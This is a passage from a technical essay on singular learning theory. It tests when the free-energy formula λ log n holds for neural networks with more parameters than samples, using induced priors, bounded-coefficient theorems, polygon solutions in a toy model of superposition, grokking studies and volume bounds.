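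Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that λ would also be low for an activation whose Taylor series has few terms. For example, suppose only the powers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on occur. Kurumadani's rule counts powers until their exponents add up to 128, including a fraction of the last one. This gives 6.8 powers, and λ is at most half that, or 3.4.

The linear network behaves well only because it has one input, one output and two layers. Adding layers can spoil this, as the earlier chain of 20 multiplied weights showed. According to Vaintrob's earlier post, adding inputs and outputs can too. He considers a two-layer linear network learning a target matrix whose singular values, the sizes of its independent components, fall off like i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. He takes this power law from measurements of trained weight matrices.

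Applying the theory at finite n would mean treating the small singular values as zero and the large ones as clearly nonzero. But with α = 0.5, the hundredth singular value is 0.1 and the next is 0.0995, so there is no natural cutoff. Vaintrob says the resulting prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He doesn't include the calculation, so this claim is less well supported than the tanh argument, but the 1/i² spectrum fails for the same reason, which can be checked by hand.

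His other example is a network that learns modular addition, or addition on a clock face. He cites a theory, tested by experiment, in which each hidden unit's weights are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. To a first approximation, each unit then adds a fixed amount to the free energy. That amount comes from an integral over the distribution rather than from any single singularity. He thinks the finite-sample problem is typical of realistic networks, but allows that worst-case arguments are often too pessimistic in practice.

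### When a small estimate is a warning

In all of these examples, λ̂ starts low and rises towards its limit as the data resolve more directions. Sampling error can also make λ̂ too low. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) compares sampled estimates with exact values for small networks with polynomial activations and repeated weights, and the estimates are too low in every configuration. For networks whose units square their input, the estimate is 9.7 per cent below the exact value at depth 1 and 75.2 per cent below it at depth 5.

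The comparison doesn't separate sampler error from limited resolution, and the largest configurations were numerically unstable. But part of such a shortfall can remain even with perfect sampling. When the multiplicity m is 2, the leading terms of the expansion make λ̂ about 1/log(nβ) lower than λ. At nβ = 1,000 this gap is 0.14, a large share of a coefficient below one.

A small λ̂ can thus mean that the limit behind λ log n has not been reached. The model with 51 equal curvatures has a small λ̂ because λ is small, but the 1/i² model has one because 10,000 samples determine only about the first hundred of its million directions. With a hundred times as much data and the same default setting, the first model's estimate stays at 25.5, while the second's rises from 25.6 to 211.

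## Conditions under which the substitution is sound

The model with 51 equal curvatures has the structure the defence needs, because only 51 of its million parameters affect the loss. A network's parameters rarely divide this neatly, but the network can have the same structure in a less obvious form if its predictions depend on the weights only through a few combinations of them.

### From d parameters to r functions

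Suppose every prediction depends on w only through r numbers, t = (t1(w), …, tr(w)). A random draw of w from the prior also gives a random t, and we call the density of that t the induced prior, π*(t). Then

∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nL_n(t)) π*(t) dt.

The integral on the left has d variables and the one on the right has r. The identity is exact, and d affects the right-hand side only through the induced prior π*. If π* is smooth and positive at the true value t0, and the loss curves upward in every direction of t, the right-hand side describes a regular model with r parameters. Its λ is r/2, and its remainder is the one given earlier for regular models, with r in place of d and π* in place of φ.

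Hodgkinson and colleagues use this reduction with the network's outputs on the training inputs as t, for a very wide class of networks with more parameters than targets. For linear regression with independent normal priors of variance τ on the weights, they find that the outputs have a normal prior with covariance τXXᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs. In the first section's regression with 1,000 weights and 100 samples, this covariance is 1,000 times the identity, and the integral over 100 outputs gives the same 345 nats as before. But here r equals the number of targets, so it grows with every new sample, which rules out an expansion in large n. Hodgkinson and colleagues expand in a shrinking noise level instead.

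The defence needs an r that stays fixed and small, as it does in the earlier network with 1,000 hidden units that square their input. There r is 66, the number of coefficients in the network's quadratic function, and λ is 33. Suppose there are 1,000 samples with standard normal inputs, the target's coefficients are all small, and every weight has a standard normal prior. Each coefficient of the network's function is a sum of 1,000 independent terms, so the induced prior on the coefficients is close to normal, with standard deviations between 30 and 65. With the population loss in place of the training loss, λ log n is 228 nats and the remainder is about 270. If the output weights instead have variance one over the number of hidden units, here 1/1,000, the network's outputs stay at a moderate size and the remainder falls to about 45 nats. Doubling the number of hidden units adds 23 nats to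 the remainder under the first prior and almost nothing under the second.

The defence is strongest in this case, where the network has 12 times as many parameters as samples and, with a sensible prior, λ log n gives most of the complexity term. The argument requires that r is much smaller than n, that the induced prior is neither tiny nor steep near t0, and that the training loss stays close to the population loss where the posterior is concentrated.

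### How small r has to be

Even in linear regression, the sample covariance of the inputs differs from the population covariance. With normal inputs, this difference changes the free energy by about r²/(4n) nats, which is 1 nat for r = 66 and n = 1,000 but 25 nats for r = 1,000 and n = 10,000. The error is therefore small compared with the complexity term when r is well below n, but it is small in nats only when r² is small compared with n.

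In practice the predictions will depend on r functions only approximately. Let L be the loss and L′ a simplified version that depends only on those r functions. The difference between the two free energies lies between the average of nL − nL′ over the posterior for L and its average over the posterior for L′. So nL′ only has to be close to nL wherever either posterior puts its weight.

By this standard, the model with curvatures 1/i² has no suitable r. With n = 10,000 samples, the neglected directions beyond the r-th contribute about n/(2r) nats, which falls below 1 nat only when r exceeds about 5,000, half the sample size.

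The same bounds apply when L is the training loss and L′ the population loss, both measured relative to their values at w0. If networks drawn from the posterior have a training loss 0.1 nats below their population loss, then with 50,000 samples the free energy could be as much as 5,000 nats lower than the value calculated from the population loss. In a regular model with r parameters, n times this gap averages only about r nats. A user can estimate the gap from the training and test losses of the sampled networks, and a value of n times the gap far above 2λ̂ is a sign of memorisation.

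### A prior that makes the solution unlikely

The model y = |w|²x plus standard normal noise, with standard normal inputs x and a true |w|² of 1, shows how much the induced prior matters. Its predictions depend on the weights only through t = |w|², and the population loss exceeds its minimum by ½(t − 1)². So λ is ½ and m is 1 for every dimension d of w.

Suppose d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, with an independent standard normal prior on each weight. Under this prior |w|² is usually between 900 and 1,100, and values near 1 are extremely rare. The log density of the induced prior at t = 1 is −2,952, while λ log n is 6.9. The complexity term is 2,958 nats.

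If each weight has prior variance 1/1,000 instead, |w|² is usually within 0.1 of 1. The log density at t = 1 is then 2.2, and the complexity term is 3.8 nats. So two models with the same λ, m, d and data differ by 2,954 nats. For the standard normal prior, the complexity term grows roughly like (d/2)(log d − 1), so no single bound holds for all d.

The smaller variance helps because it happens to match the truth. If the true |w|² were 2, its log density under that prior would be −152. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that with priors of covariance I/d in linear regression, the induced prior concentrates as d grows, so d plays the role that sample size usually does. The same happens here, where the induced prior has a standard deviation of √(2/d) and the complexity term is close to ½ log(1 + 2n/d). With ten million parameters and a million samples, this term is 0.09 nats, because the prior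 already fixes |w|² more precisely than the data can. The expansion predicts 6.9 nats, which is too high, but only by about 7 nats.

The steepness of π* is a separate problem from its height. If log π* changes by s over one standard deviation of the posterior for t, the free energy shifts by about s²/2. For the standard normal prior, s is 0.5 at a million samples, which hardly matters. At 10,000 samples it is 5, which shifts the free energy by about 12 nats. The substitution fails for the earlier chain of 20 multiplied weights, which also has r = 1, because the induced prior for the product is extremely steep near zero.

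The induced prior can change λ. Suppose the model depends on its d parameters only through t = |w|², and the true value of t is 0. The gradient of t vanishes at w = 0, and the induced density near t = 0 behaves like t^(d/2 − 1). As a result, λ is d/4, or 250 for 1,000 parameters, even though the model depends on only one function of them. The formula λ = r/2 holds only if the induced density is positive and finite at the truth.

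An estimator that starts from the trained weights returns the same number for both priors, because it uses the Gaussian pull in place of the prior. With γ = 1 and the default temperature, an ideal sampler returns λ̂ = 2.2, so λ̂ log n is 30 nats. That is about a hundredth of the complexity term under one prior and eight times the term under the other. Sampling with the actual prior at the same temperature wouldn't detect the 2,952 nats either, because a constant factor in the density cancels from every average, and only the steepness of the prior affects the result.

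### What the bounded-coefficient theorems hold fixed

Several theorems show that the learning coefficient λ stays bounded as a network grows, which is the best support for the idea that extra parameters are harmless. But each theorem holds the network fixed while the sample size n grows.

Nagayasu and Watanabe prove their bound for deep ReLU networks by restricting the integral to a set where the weights needed to represent the true function lie within 1/√n of their true values and the spare units are inactive. The constant C comes from the smallest prior density on this set and the part of the set's volume that does not depend on n.

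C can be estimated for the earlier example, which has 5 true hidden units and a learner with 1,000. When the inputs are nonnegative, the construction switches off a spare unit by making its 10 incoming weights and its bias negative. Under a symmetric prior with independent weights, this has probability 2^−11, which adds 7.6 nats to C per unit and 7,586 nats for the 995 spare units. By comparison, 30.5 log n is 211 nats at 1,000 samples.

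A cruder bound, which involves no learning, is that the complexity term is at most n times the prior average of the population loss above its minimum. If that average is 1 nat, the bound on the ReLU network becomes tighter than this one only after about 7,900 samples. The true remainder may be far smaller than C, since switching units off is only one way to fit the target, but the theorem does not prove this.

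Nagayasu and Watanabe add that the same inequality holds for targets no ReLU network can represent, provided the learner contains a network whose population loss is within o(1/n) of the target's entropy. Meeting this condition usually requires a larger reference network as n grows, so both the coefficient and C grow with n.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, extend the argument to convolutional networks. Their bound on λ grows with every extra convolutional layer unless the network has skip connections. With them, the bound depends only on the true network, because a spare layer can output zero while the skip connection carries the signal past it.

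They tested this on synthetic 4 × 4 images labelled by a network with 26 parameters. The learners had two, three or four convolutional layers, counting the input as one, and up to 346 parameters. They compared n times the measured error, which should be about λ, with their bounds. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Learner | n × test error | Bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
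| 3 layers, no skip connections | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| 4 layers, no skip connections | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| 3 layers, skip connections | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| 4 layers, skip connections | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

With skip connections, adding layers barely changes the error, which supports the theorem. However, three of the five values lie above their supposed upper bounds, two of them by more than two standard errors. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute an unexpectedly low value to slow convergence of the sampler, which could also explain the high ones. They don't report the number of training samples, so it is unclear whether any learner had more parameters than data.

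Each extra layer in this experiment has 148 weights and biases, all of which are negative in the proof. Under a symmetric prior, this sign constraint adds 103 nats per layer to C, while the bound on λ stays at 13.

For linear networks, Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ, which sufficiently wide layers do not affect. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* lists Aoyagi's assumptions, which are a smooth prior with compact support that is positive at the true weights, and a true function that the network can represent. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) spells out the second assumption, which requires the true map to be linear with rank at most the width of the narrowest layer. Aoyagi writes the remainder as O_n(1), and the subscript rightly limits the claim to growth in n.

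Consider a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and H hidden units that learns the zero map. For every H of at least 200, λ is 5,000. With H = 10,000 the network has two million parameters, and we give it a million samples, so d is greater than n. The predictions depend only on the 10,000 entries of the product matrix. Under a standard normal prior on the weights, each entry has variance H, and the complexity term is close to

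5,000 log n + 5,000 log H.

The term λ log n is 69,000 nats and the remainder is 46,000. If the weights have prior variance 1/√H instead, the entries have variance one and the remainder is only about −50 nats. λ is the same under both priors and at every width, and Aoyagi's theorem holds for both.

This happens because λ does not depend on constant factors in the loss or prior. Watanabe lists a comparison rule that makes such theorems easier to prove. If one model's loss is at most a constant times another's, and its prior is at least a constant times the other's, then its λ is no larger, however extreme the constants are. In the |w|² example, the two prior densities near the solution differ by a factor of about e^2954, yet they are equivalent under this rule.

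Whether λ stays bounded as the network widens depends on the activation function. In Kurumadani's count, a linear activation supplies one power of the input and a polynomial one finitely many, so the bound stops growing once the network is wide enough. An analytic activation that isn't a polynomial, such as tanh, supplies infinitely many, and the bound can keep growing. A spare ReLU unit can be off across a whole region of weights, so it adds to the constant but not to the exponent λ. A tanh unit contributes exactly nothing only on a thin set of weights, so extra tanh units raise λ. For neural networks in general, Watanabe writes that it is unknown how λ depends on the size of the learner.

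### Checks to run on a trained network

Before relying on λ̂ log n, a user can test whether λ̂ stays flat from roughly nβ = 1 to nβ = n. The behavior of λ̂ beyond β = 1 affects λ but not the free energy at the current sample size. If the plateau starts only at nβ = 100 and λ̂ is negligible below that, λ̂ log n is too high by log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats per unit of λ̂.

Varying nβ over three orders of magnitude is usually enough to reveal the failures described earlier. Between nβ = 1,000 and nβ = 1,000,000, λ̂ grows about 32-fold for the 1/i² spectrum. For the wide tanh network, it would grow 4-fold under the conjectured (log nβ)² growth.

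The sampler can produce a false plateau in λ̂, though. A chain is stable only if the step size η is below 4/(nβh), where h is the largest curvature, so raising nβ requires smaller steps. If the number of steps T stays fixed, the chain still resolves only directions with curvature above about h/(4T). For a quadratic loss with a negligible pull γ, λ̂ is then the same at every nβ, even if the chain is nowhere near equilibrium. To avoid this, T has to be at least nβh/(4γ), which is 1.25 million steps for h = 100, γ = 1 and nβ = 50,000.

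Another useful check is to widen the network at fixed n and see whether λ̂ changes. If λ̂ rises with width, the extra parameters matter at this sample size, but a stable λ̂ can mislead in two ways. First, when the network fits its training data exactly, λ̂ can stay near N/2 at every width, where N is the number of targets. Doubling the data can reveal this, because it roughly doubles such a λ̂ but barely changes one that reflects the model. Second, there may be too little data to resolve what the extra width adds, as with the earlier tanh networks at a million samples.

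The most direct check is to compare λ̂ log n with the area under the curve of λ̂ against log β, where λ̂ is estimated by sampling with the actual prior. The table does this for the |w|² model, using the population loss. The columns labelled "nats" give the area up to the stated value of nβ.

| nβ | λ̂, prior variance 1 | Nats | λ̂, prior variance 1/1,000 | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 199 | 603 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
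| 1 | 234 | 1,640 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 160 | 2,603 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 | 2,944 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.62 | 2,958 | 0.50 | 3.8 |

At the bottom of the table, both estimates are close to λ = ½ and don't distinguish the two models. Almost 90 per cent of the 2,958 nats comes from below nβ = 100, where the sampled weights have |w|² of 2.8 or more and no longer resemble the solution. The trapezium rule recovers 2,957 nats from just one estimate per decade between nβ = 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶.

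The curve is harder to estimate for a real network, because chains that start from the trained weights may not leave that region at small β, even when the prior favours other regions. The estimate would then miss the largest part of the area under the curve. A user can check for this by also starting chains from prior draws and comparing the results. The full curve is probably out of reach for large networks, but a user can compute it for small versions of the same architecture to see how the gap between the area and λ̂ log n changes with width. In the two-layer linear network with standard normal weights, this gap grows by about 12,000 nats as the width goes from 1,000 to 10,000, while λ remains 5,000.

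## Comparing two solutions with the formula

Most people who apply the expansion to networks never compute a whole free energy. They compare two regions of parameter space in the same network, usually the neighborhoods of two different solutions, to see which holds more of the posterior probability. Anything the two regions' free energies share cancels, so even a remainder of 12,000 nats doesn't affect the comparison if it is the same in both.

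### What cancels

The posterior probability of a region A is the integral of exp(−nL_n(w))φ(w) over A, divided by the same integral over all parameters. The divisor is the same for every region. So if F_A is minus the log of the integral over A, and F_B the same for B, the posterior odds of A against B are exactly exp(F_B − F_A). Applying the expansion to each region gives

F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n,

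where L_A and L_B are the lowest losses in the two regions, and λ_A and λ_B are the local learning coefficients there. The posterior favours A when the right-hand side is negative. Since n grows faster than log n, a region with a lower loss but a higher λ starts behind and overtakes at some critical sample size.

The approximation drops the difference between the two log log n terms and the difference between the two remainders, R_A − R_B. R_A − R_B is zero only if the constants from the curvatures, the prior and the noise have the same sum in both regions.

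Small learning coefficients rarely justify using the formula to compare two solutions, A and B, whose coefficients differ. With a standard normal prior centred on the minimum, a direction that has curvature h in A and is flat in B adds ½ log(1 + nh) nats to A's free energy, while the formula adds ½ log n.

Directions that curve in both regions can matter even more. Suppose there are 100,000 samples, and 1,020 directions curve in A and 1,000 in B, so the coefficients are 510 and 500. Suppose also that A's loss is lower by 0.001 nats per sample, which gives A an advantage of 100 nats. B's lower coefficient gives it an advantage of 10 log 100,000, or 115 nats. The formula therefore favours B by 15 nats, or odds of nearly 4 million to one.

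Now suppose that the 1,000 shared directions are 10 per cent wider in A, so one must move 10 per cent further to raise the loss by the same amount. This multiplies A's low-loss volume by 1.1^1000, which adds 1,000 × log 1.1, or 95 nats, to its log volume. A is now ahead by 80 nats. A 1.5 per cent difference in width would have been enough to cancel B's lead.

The learning coefficients are still 510 and 500. With the default temperature, γ = 1, and curvatures near one, the extra width changes λ̂ by about 0.01, which would change the formula's free energy by 0.14 nats.

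### Polygons in a toy model

The toy model of superposition is a small network that Anthropic researchers built to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. It compresses c inputs into a few hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses two hidden numbers and samples with only one nonzero input. Each input then has a bias and two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At the good solutions, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons.

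With six inputs, d is 18. The 5-gon reconstructs five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687. The 6-gon reconstructs all six, with a loss of 0.0482. Near both polygons the loss is quadratic in every direction that changes it, so λ is half the number of such directions. Rotating the 5-gon leaves the loss unchanged, as do small changes to the ignored input's two weights and bias, provided the bias is negative enough. That leaves 14 directions, so λ is 7. For the 6-gon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions remain and λ is 8.5.

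From these four numbers alone, the 6-gon should overtake the 5-gon at 445 samples. Chen, Lau and colleagues also include a constant term for the density of their standard normal prior at each polygon. This term adds 2.75 nats more to the 6-gon's free energy than to the 5-gon's, because the 6-gon's weights are larger, and moves the predicted crossing to 601 samples.

To test this, they drew parameters from the posterior with a Markov chain sampler, running six chains on each of ten data sets per sample size. They sorted the draws by the number of corners and the number of positive biases. The posterior switched from mostly 5-gons to mostly 6-gons between 600 and 700 samples, very close to the prediction. They don't rely on the results below 400 samples, where many draws lie far from any known polygon. At 4,000 samples, the chains got stuck near their starting points. So the test covers sample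 sizes of roughly 20 to 60 times d.

The agreement is less secure than it looks, because Chen, Lau and colleagues define the likelihood with a factor of ½ in front of the squared error but omit this factor from the losses in their prediction. If the sampler used the likelihood as written, the loss difference in the prediction is twice what it should be, and halving it moves the predicted crossing from 601 to about 1,320.

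The prior density is also only one of the constants. The ignored input's weights and bias can vary freely only within a small region with a prior probability of about 1.4 per cent, which adds 4.3 nats to the 5-gon's free energy. The curvatures lower the 6-gon's free energy relative to the 5-gon's by roughly another 4.3 nats, because the 6-gon's three extra directions curve only weakly.

Expanding the loss to second order around each polygon, with the likelihood as written, and counting every relabelling of the inputs gives an estimated total remainder of about −12 nats for the 5-gon and −18 for the 6-gon. At 600 samples, λ log n is 45 nats for the 5-gon and 54 for the 6-gon, so the remainder is far from negligible even with 18 parameters. About 12 nats of it cancel in the comparison, but the other 6 lower the predicted crossing to about 225 samples.

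Using all the limiting constants predicts the crossing less accurately than using only the one that Chen, Lau and colleagues included. Two finite-sample effects, both of which favour the 5-gon, probably explain why the real crossing comes later. At a few hundred samples, the ignored input's weights can lie well outside the flat region with little penalty. The 5-gon can also ignore whichever input is rarest in the sample.

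Near 600 samples, each additional sample changes the free energy difference between the two solutions by about 0.008 nats, so an error of one nat moves the crossing by about 130 samples. The gap between the two polygons' losses on the data varies between data sets with a standard deviation of about 2 nats. The experiment confirms the order of the two solutions and the rough sample size at which they change places, but the match to within 100 samples is partly luck.

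The smaller versions of the model are weaker tests. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss and is best at every sample size. With five inputs, d is 15, and the theory correctly predicts that a 5-gon replaces a 4-gon in sampling. But the loss has no well-defined second derivatives at the 4-gon, and Chen, Lau and colleagues get four possible values of λ there, from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction of approach. With their losses and prior constants, these values put the predicted crossing anywhere from about 190 to 380 samples.

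### Gradient descent on the same polygons

This comparison concerns the posterior, which changes as n grows. Gradient descent changes the parameters over training time on a fixed data set, and the derivation of the expansion doesn't involve training time.

Chen, Lau and colleagues also trained the six-input network by gradient descent on 1,000 samples, usually starting near a 4-gon. The loss stayed level for long stretches while the network was near one polygon, then dropped suddenly as it moved to another. λ̂ rose with each drop, and the formula predicts the same order of solutions as n grows. They propose that for each such jump in training, there is a sample size at which the posterior shifts between the same two solutions. Murfet, a co-author, argues in a forum comment that for large enough n, the only real obstacle to this is that the second solution must have a higher learning coefficient.

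The sample sizes are not always large enough for that argument. For a jump from a variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon, the crossing is at 380 samples with the prior constant and 327 without it, so the constant matters little. For two other jumps, between more degenerate 4-gons, any crossing would be at such small n that its existence depends on the constants. Chen, Lau and colleagues call the evidence for those two jumps inconclusive.

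A transition in the posterior need not occur in training. They confirmed the change from 5-gon to 6-gon by sampling the posterior, but it never appeared in their training runs. They note that a barrier of high loss between two solutions can keep gradient descent from crossing, even when the posterior strongly favours the other solution.

### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, a network memorises its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. If both the memorising and the generalising solution have almost zero training loss, their loss terms nearly cancel, and under the formula the solution with the lower λ has more posterior probability.

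*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies this to networks that learn addition modulo a prime p. The main experiment uses p = 53 and a network with 1,024 hidden units that square their input. The network has 162,816 parameters and at most 2,809 sums to train on, so d is at least about 58 times n. Averaged over 100 runs, λ̂ rose to a peak while the network was memorising and fell as it began to generalise. Because λ̂ is computed from training data alone, its fall is a useful sign that generalisation is under way.

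The direction agrees with the prediction, but the study didn't sample the posterior, so it doesn't show which solution the posterior favours. It says that it uses the theory to rank solutions and doesn't treat sample size as training time.

The study also derives formulas for λ, which rank the two solutions in the opposite order. For p = 53 and 1,024 units, the memorising solution has a λ between 2,783 and 27,136, while the generalising solution has a λ of 80,896. Even if the network trains on all 2,809 sums, λ log n would favour the memorising solution by more than 400,000 nats, or about 150 nats per sample, which is too large for the complexity term of any sensible model of these data.

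The second formula counts 161,792 directions that change the network's function, but the complete addition table has only 148,877 output values, so some of those directions can't affect the loss on any data for this task. The study calls the formula's value generic and allows that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units. The value would fall below 27,136 only if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units, and below 2,783 only if it used at most 35. In the experiments, however, the final λ̂ grew in proportion to the width, which the study takes as evidence that a wide network does not simply contain the narrow network's solution plus spare units.

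The study also tracked the sum of all curvatures. This sum and λ̂ rose and fell together until the end of grokking, after which λ̂ kept falling while the sum rose. The study's interpretation is that the network was becoming simpler while the directions it still used became sharper. Sharper directions raise the remainder, so part of the remainder was probably rising while λ log n fell. This evidence is indirect, because a few large curvatures can dominate the sum, whereas the remainder depends on the logarithms of the curvatures.

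The theorem also doesn't cover the memorising solution. As with the language models earlier, its weights do not minimise the population loss, and here they also change with the training set.

The other grokking test concerns how long the jump takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, proposes that the waiting time depends exponentially on the free energy difference between the two solutions, by analogy with a law from chemistry in which reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the sums (about 1,124 samples), and 168 of them grokked. For each network that grokked, he estimated the free energy before and after the jump as nL_n + λ̂ log n.

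The logarithm of the waiting time fell as the free energy difference rose, with a low R². Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis, but the equation he prints implies a rising line if the effective inverse temperature is positive. When he repeated the test with 60 toy models of superposition, the line rose, but it fell when he detected the jumps in a different way, and he calls that result inconclusive. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

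Two of his smaller experiments show how comparing estimates can mislead. In one, a wide ReLU network memorised a sine curve, while a linear model on sine and cosine features generalised. The network had the smaller λ̂, so with equal losses the formula would have given it the lower free energy.

In the other, he fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 samples. The estimates of λ fell below half the degree, and fell further when he restricted the inputs to a narrower interval. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so the model is regular and λ is the same for every interval, although he suggests that the narrower one makes the model singular. Narrower inputs only flatten the directions that belong to high powers, so the curvature of more directions falls below the estimator's threshold.

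| Test | d | n | Source of λ | d above n? | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, six inputs | 18 | about 100 to 1,000 | Exact | No | 6-gon overtakes 5-gon at 601 samples | Sampled posterior switched at 600 to 700 |
| Polygons, five inputs | 15 | Same range | Exact, but four candidates for the 4-gon | No | 5-gon overtakes 4-gon, at about 190 to 380 samples | Sampled posterior also switched |
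| Grokking, 2026 | 162,816 | at most 2,809 | Sampled λ̂; separate formulas | Yes | Generalising solution has the lower λ; the formulas imply the opposite | λ̂ fell during grokking; no posterior samples |
| Grokking, 2025 | Not stated | about 1,124 | Sampled λ̂ | Unclear | Waiting time exponential in the free energy difference | Weak relation, with a sign that conflicts with the printed equation |

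### When the remainder might cancel

Of these tests, only the polygon test checks the formula against a sampled posterior, and its networks have far fewer parameters than samples. It worked as well as it did because the two polygons have similar weights, 14 of the 17 directions that matter at the 6-gon have close equivalents at the 5-gon, and most of the remainder is common to both.

This kind of cancellation is plausible in larger networks when the two solutions differ in one small part, for instance when they are the same network before and after it learns a single new feature. Learning the feature must also not change the widths of the other directions much. Memorising and generalising solutions have much less in common, and their curvatures can differ in almost every direction.

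The required precision of the cancellation depends on d. The remainder at the 6-gon is about one nat per parameter in magnitude. At that rate, each solution of the 162,816-parameter grokking network would have a remainder of about 160,000 nats. Comparing the two solutions to within 10 nats would require their remainders to agree to about one part in 16,000.

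## Bounds that hold at any dimension and sample size

When d is large, it is hard to check whether two remainders cancel. An older bound on the free energy has no remainder and holds for every d and n. It uses the low-loss volume V(ε) itself, whereas the expansion uses only the exponent λ.

### The volume bound

The bound is

E[F_n] − nL(w0) ≤ min over ε of (nε − log V(ε)).

The proof restricts the marginal likelihood integral to parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum, for any ε. The integrand is positive, so this can only lower the integral. The restricted integral equals V(ε) times the average of exp(−nL_n(w)) over this low-loss set. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so F_n is at most −log V(ε) plus n times the average training loss over the set. Taking expectations over the data turns the training loss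 into the population loss, which is at most L(w0) + ε everywhere in the set.

The argument requires only that the prior not depend on the data and that the samples all come from the same distribution. The loss can have kinks, the prior can be Gaussian, and the true distribution can lie outside the model.

One can read the bound as the length of a message. Singling out the low-loss set from the prior takes −log V(ε) nats, and encoding the data with a typical member of the set instead of the best parameter adds up to ε nats per sample. A smaller ε increases the first term and decreases the second.

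Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover studied this trade-off for countable lists of models, where −log V(ε) becomes the log of one over a single model's prior probability. They called the best achievable total per sample the index of resolvability. In *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, Zhang (2006) extends the index to continuous priors and proves the volume bound for the noise-free complexity term, −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw. He also shows that the free energy is the minimum, over all distributions ρ on the parameters, of n times the average training loss under ρ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to ρ. Choosing ρ to be the prior restricted to the low-loss set gives the volume bound.

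A version in data compression uses a count of balls instead of a volume. Suppose a sender must encode a Gaussian vector with unit noise whose mean lies in a set A. *Universal coding, intrinsic volumes, and metric complexity* (2023) gives a short proof, credited to Yang and Barron, that not knowing the mean adds at most log N(A, r) + r²/2 nats to the expected code length for any r, where N(A, r) is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover A. The proof puts a uniform prior on the centres of the balls, so r²/2 corresponds to nε and log N(A, r) to −log V(ε).

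### How tight it is

If V(ε) is exactly cε^λ, the best choice of ε is λ/n, and the bound becomes

λ log n − log c + λ − λ log λ.

The bound contains the same λ log n term as the expansion, but also includes the constant c, which the expansion leaves in its remainder. It exceeds the exact noise-free complexity term by about ½ log(2πλ), which is 2 nats for λ = 10 and 7.5 nats for λ = 500,000. Replacing the integral with a single volume therefore loses little, even when λ is huge.

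The table applies the bound to models from earlier sections. The first three rows use the population loss for the complexity term, and the regression rows average over the noise and over true weights drawn from the prior.

| Model | d | n | Complexity term | Volume bound | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 20 multiplied weights | 20 | 10⁶ | below 0.0003 | 0.006 | −43 |
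| Predictions depend only on the squared norm of w, standard normal prior | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 2,958 | 2,959 | 6.9 |
| Curvatures 1/i² | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 154 | 157 | 4.6 million |
| Linear regression | 1,000 | 100 | 345 | 2,807 | 2,303 |
| The same regression, volume on the training inputs | 1,000 | 100 | 345 | 398 | – |

In the first three rows, the bound is nearly exact, while the expansion's leading terms are badly wrong. In the fourth row, the bound is valid but eight times too large, because it includes a penalty for locating all 1,000 weights, even along the 900 directions that the samples don't constrain.

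We can fix this by changing the proof slightly, so that it holds the training inputs constant and averages only over the labels. If the model contains the truth, the same three steps still work if we replace V(ε) with the prior probability that the average excess loss on those inputs is at most ε. For the regression this gives 398 nats. Most of the remaining 53 nats come from the label noise. The posterior can partly fit this noise, which lowers the true complexity term by 50 nats on average.

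For a network with more parameters than data, the relevant volume is the volume of parameters that predict well on the training inputs. This can be vastly larger than the volume of parameters that predict well everywhere.

### Lower bounds

The volume also gives a lower bound on the noise-free complexity term. Parameters inside the low-loss set contribute at most V(ε) to the integral, and parameters outside it contribute at most exp(−nε). As ε grows from zero, nε rises and −log V(ε) falls, so they are normally equal at some ε, which Zhang calls the critical prior-mass radius. Call their common value B. The noise-free complexity term then lies between B − log 2 and 2B for any d and n. This range of about a factor of two is too wide for comparing models, but it rules out errors like those in the last column of the table.

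Noise makes the actual free energy harder to bound from below. If the model contains the truth, the expected complexity term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the data and the model's averaged distribution, so it cannot be negative. This is the only general lower bound here, and the regression shows how far the noisy and noise-free values can differ.

If the truth lies outside the model, the expected free energy can fall below nL(w0), so zero is no longer a lower bound on their difference. In the earlier example, the coin is fair but the model allows only biased probabilities on either side of 1/2. After a million flips, the posterior concentrates on whichever side happens to fit better, and the expected free energy is about 150 nats below nL(w0). The volume bound is 13 nats above nL(w0), which is valid but very loose.

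*Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) proves two-sided bounds that look more like Watanabe's formula. The proof starts from a product of powers on the unit cube, the form that resolution of singularities produces. As with the earlier chain, minus the log of the loss at a random parameter is a sum of independent exponential variables, whose rates here are the ratios that determine λ. Comparing this sum with simpler ones shows that the integral of exp(−nK) lies between C1 and C2 times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

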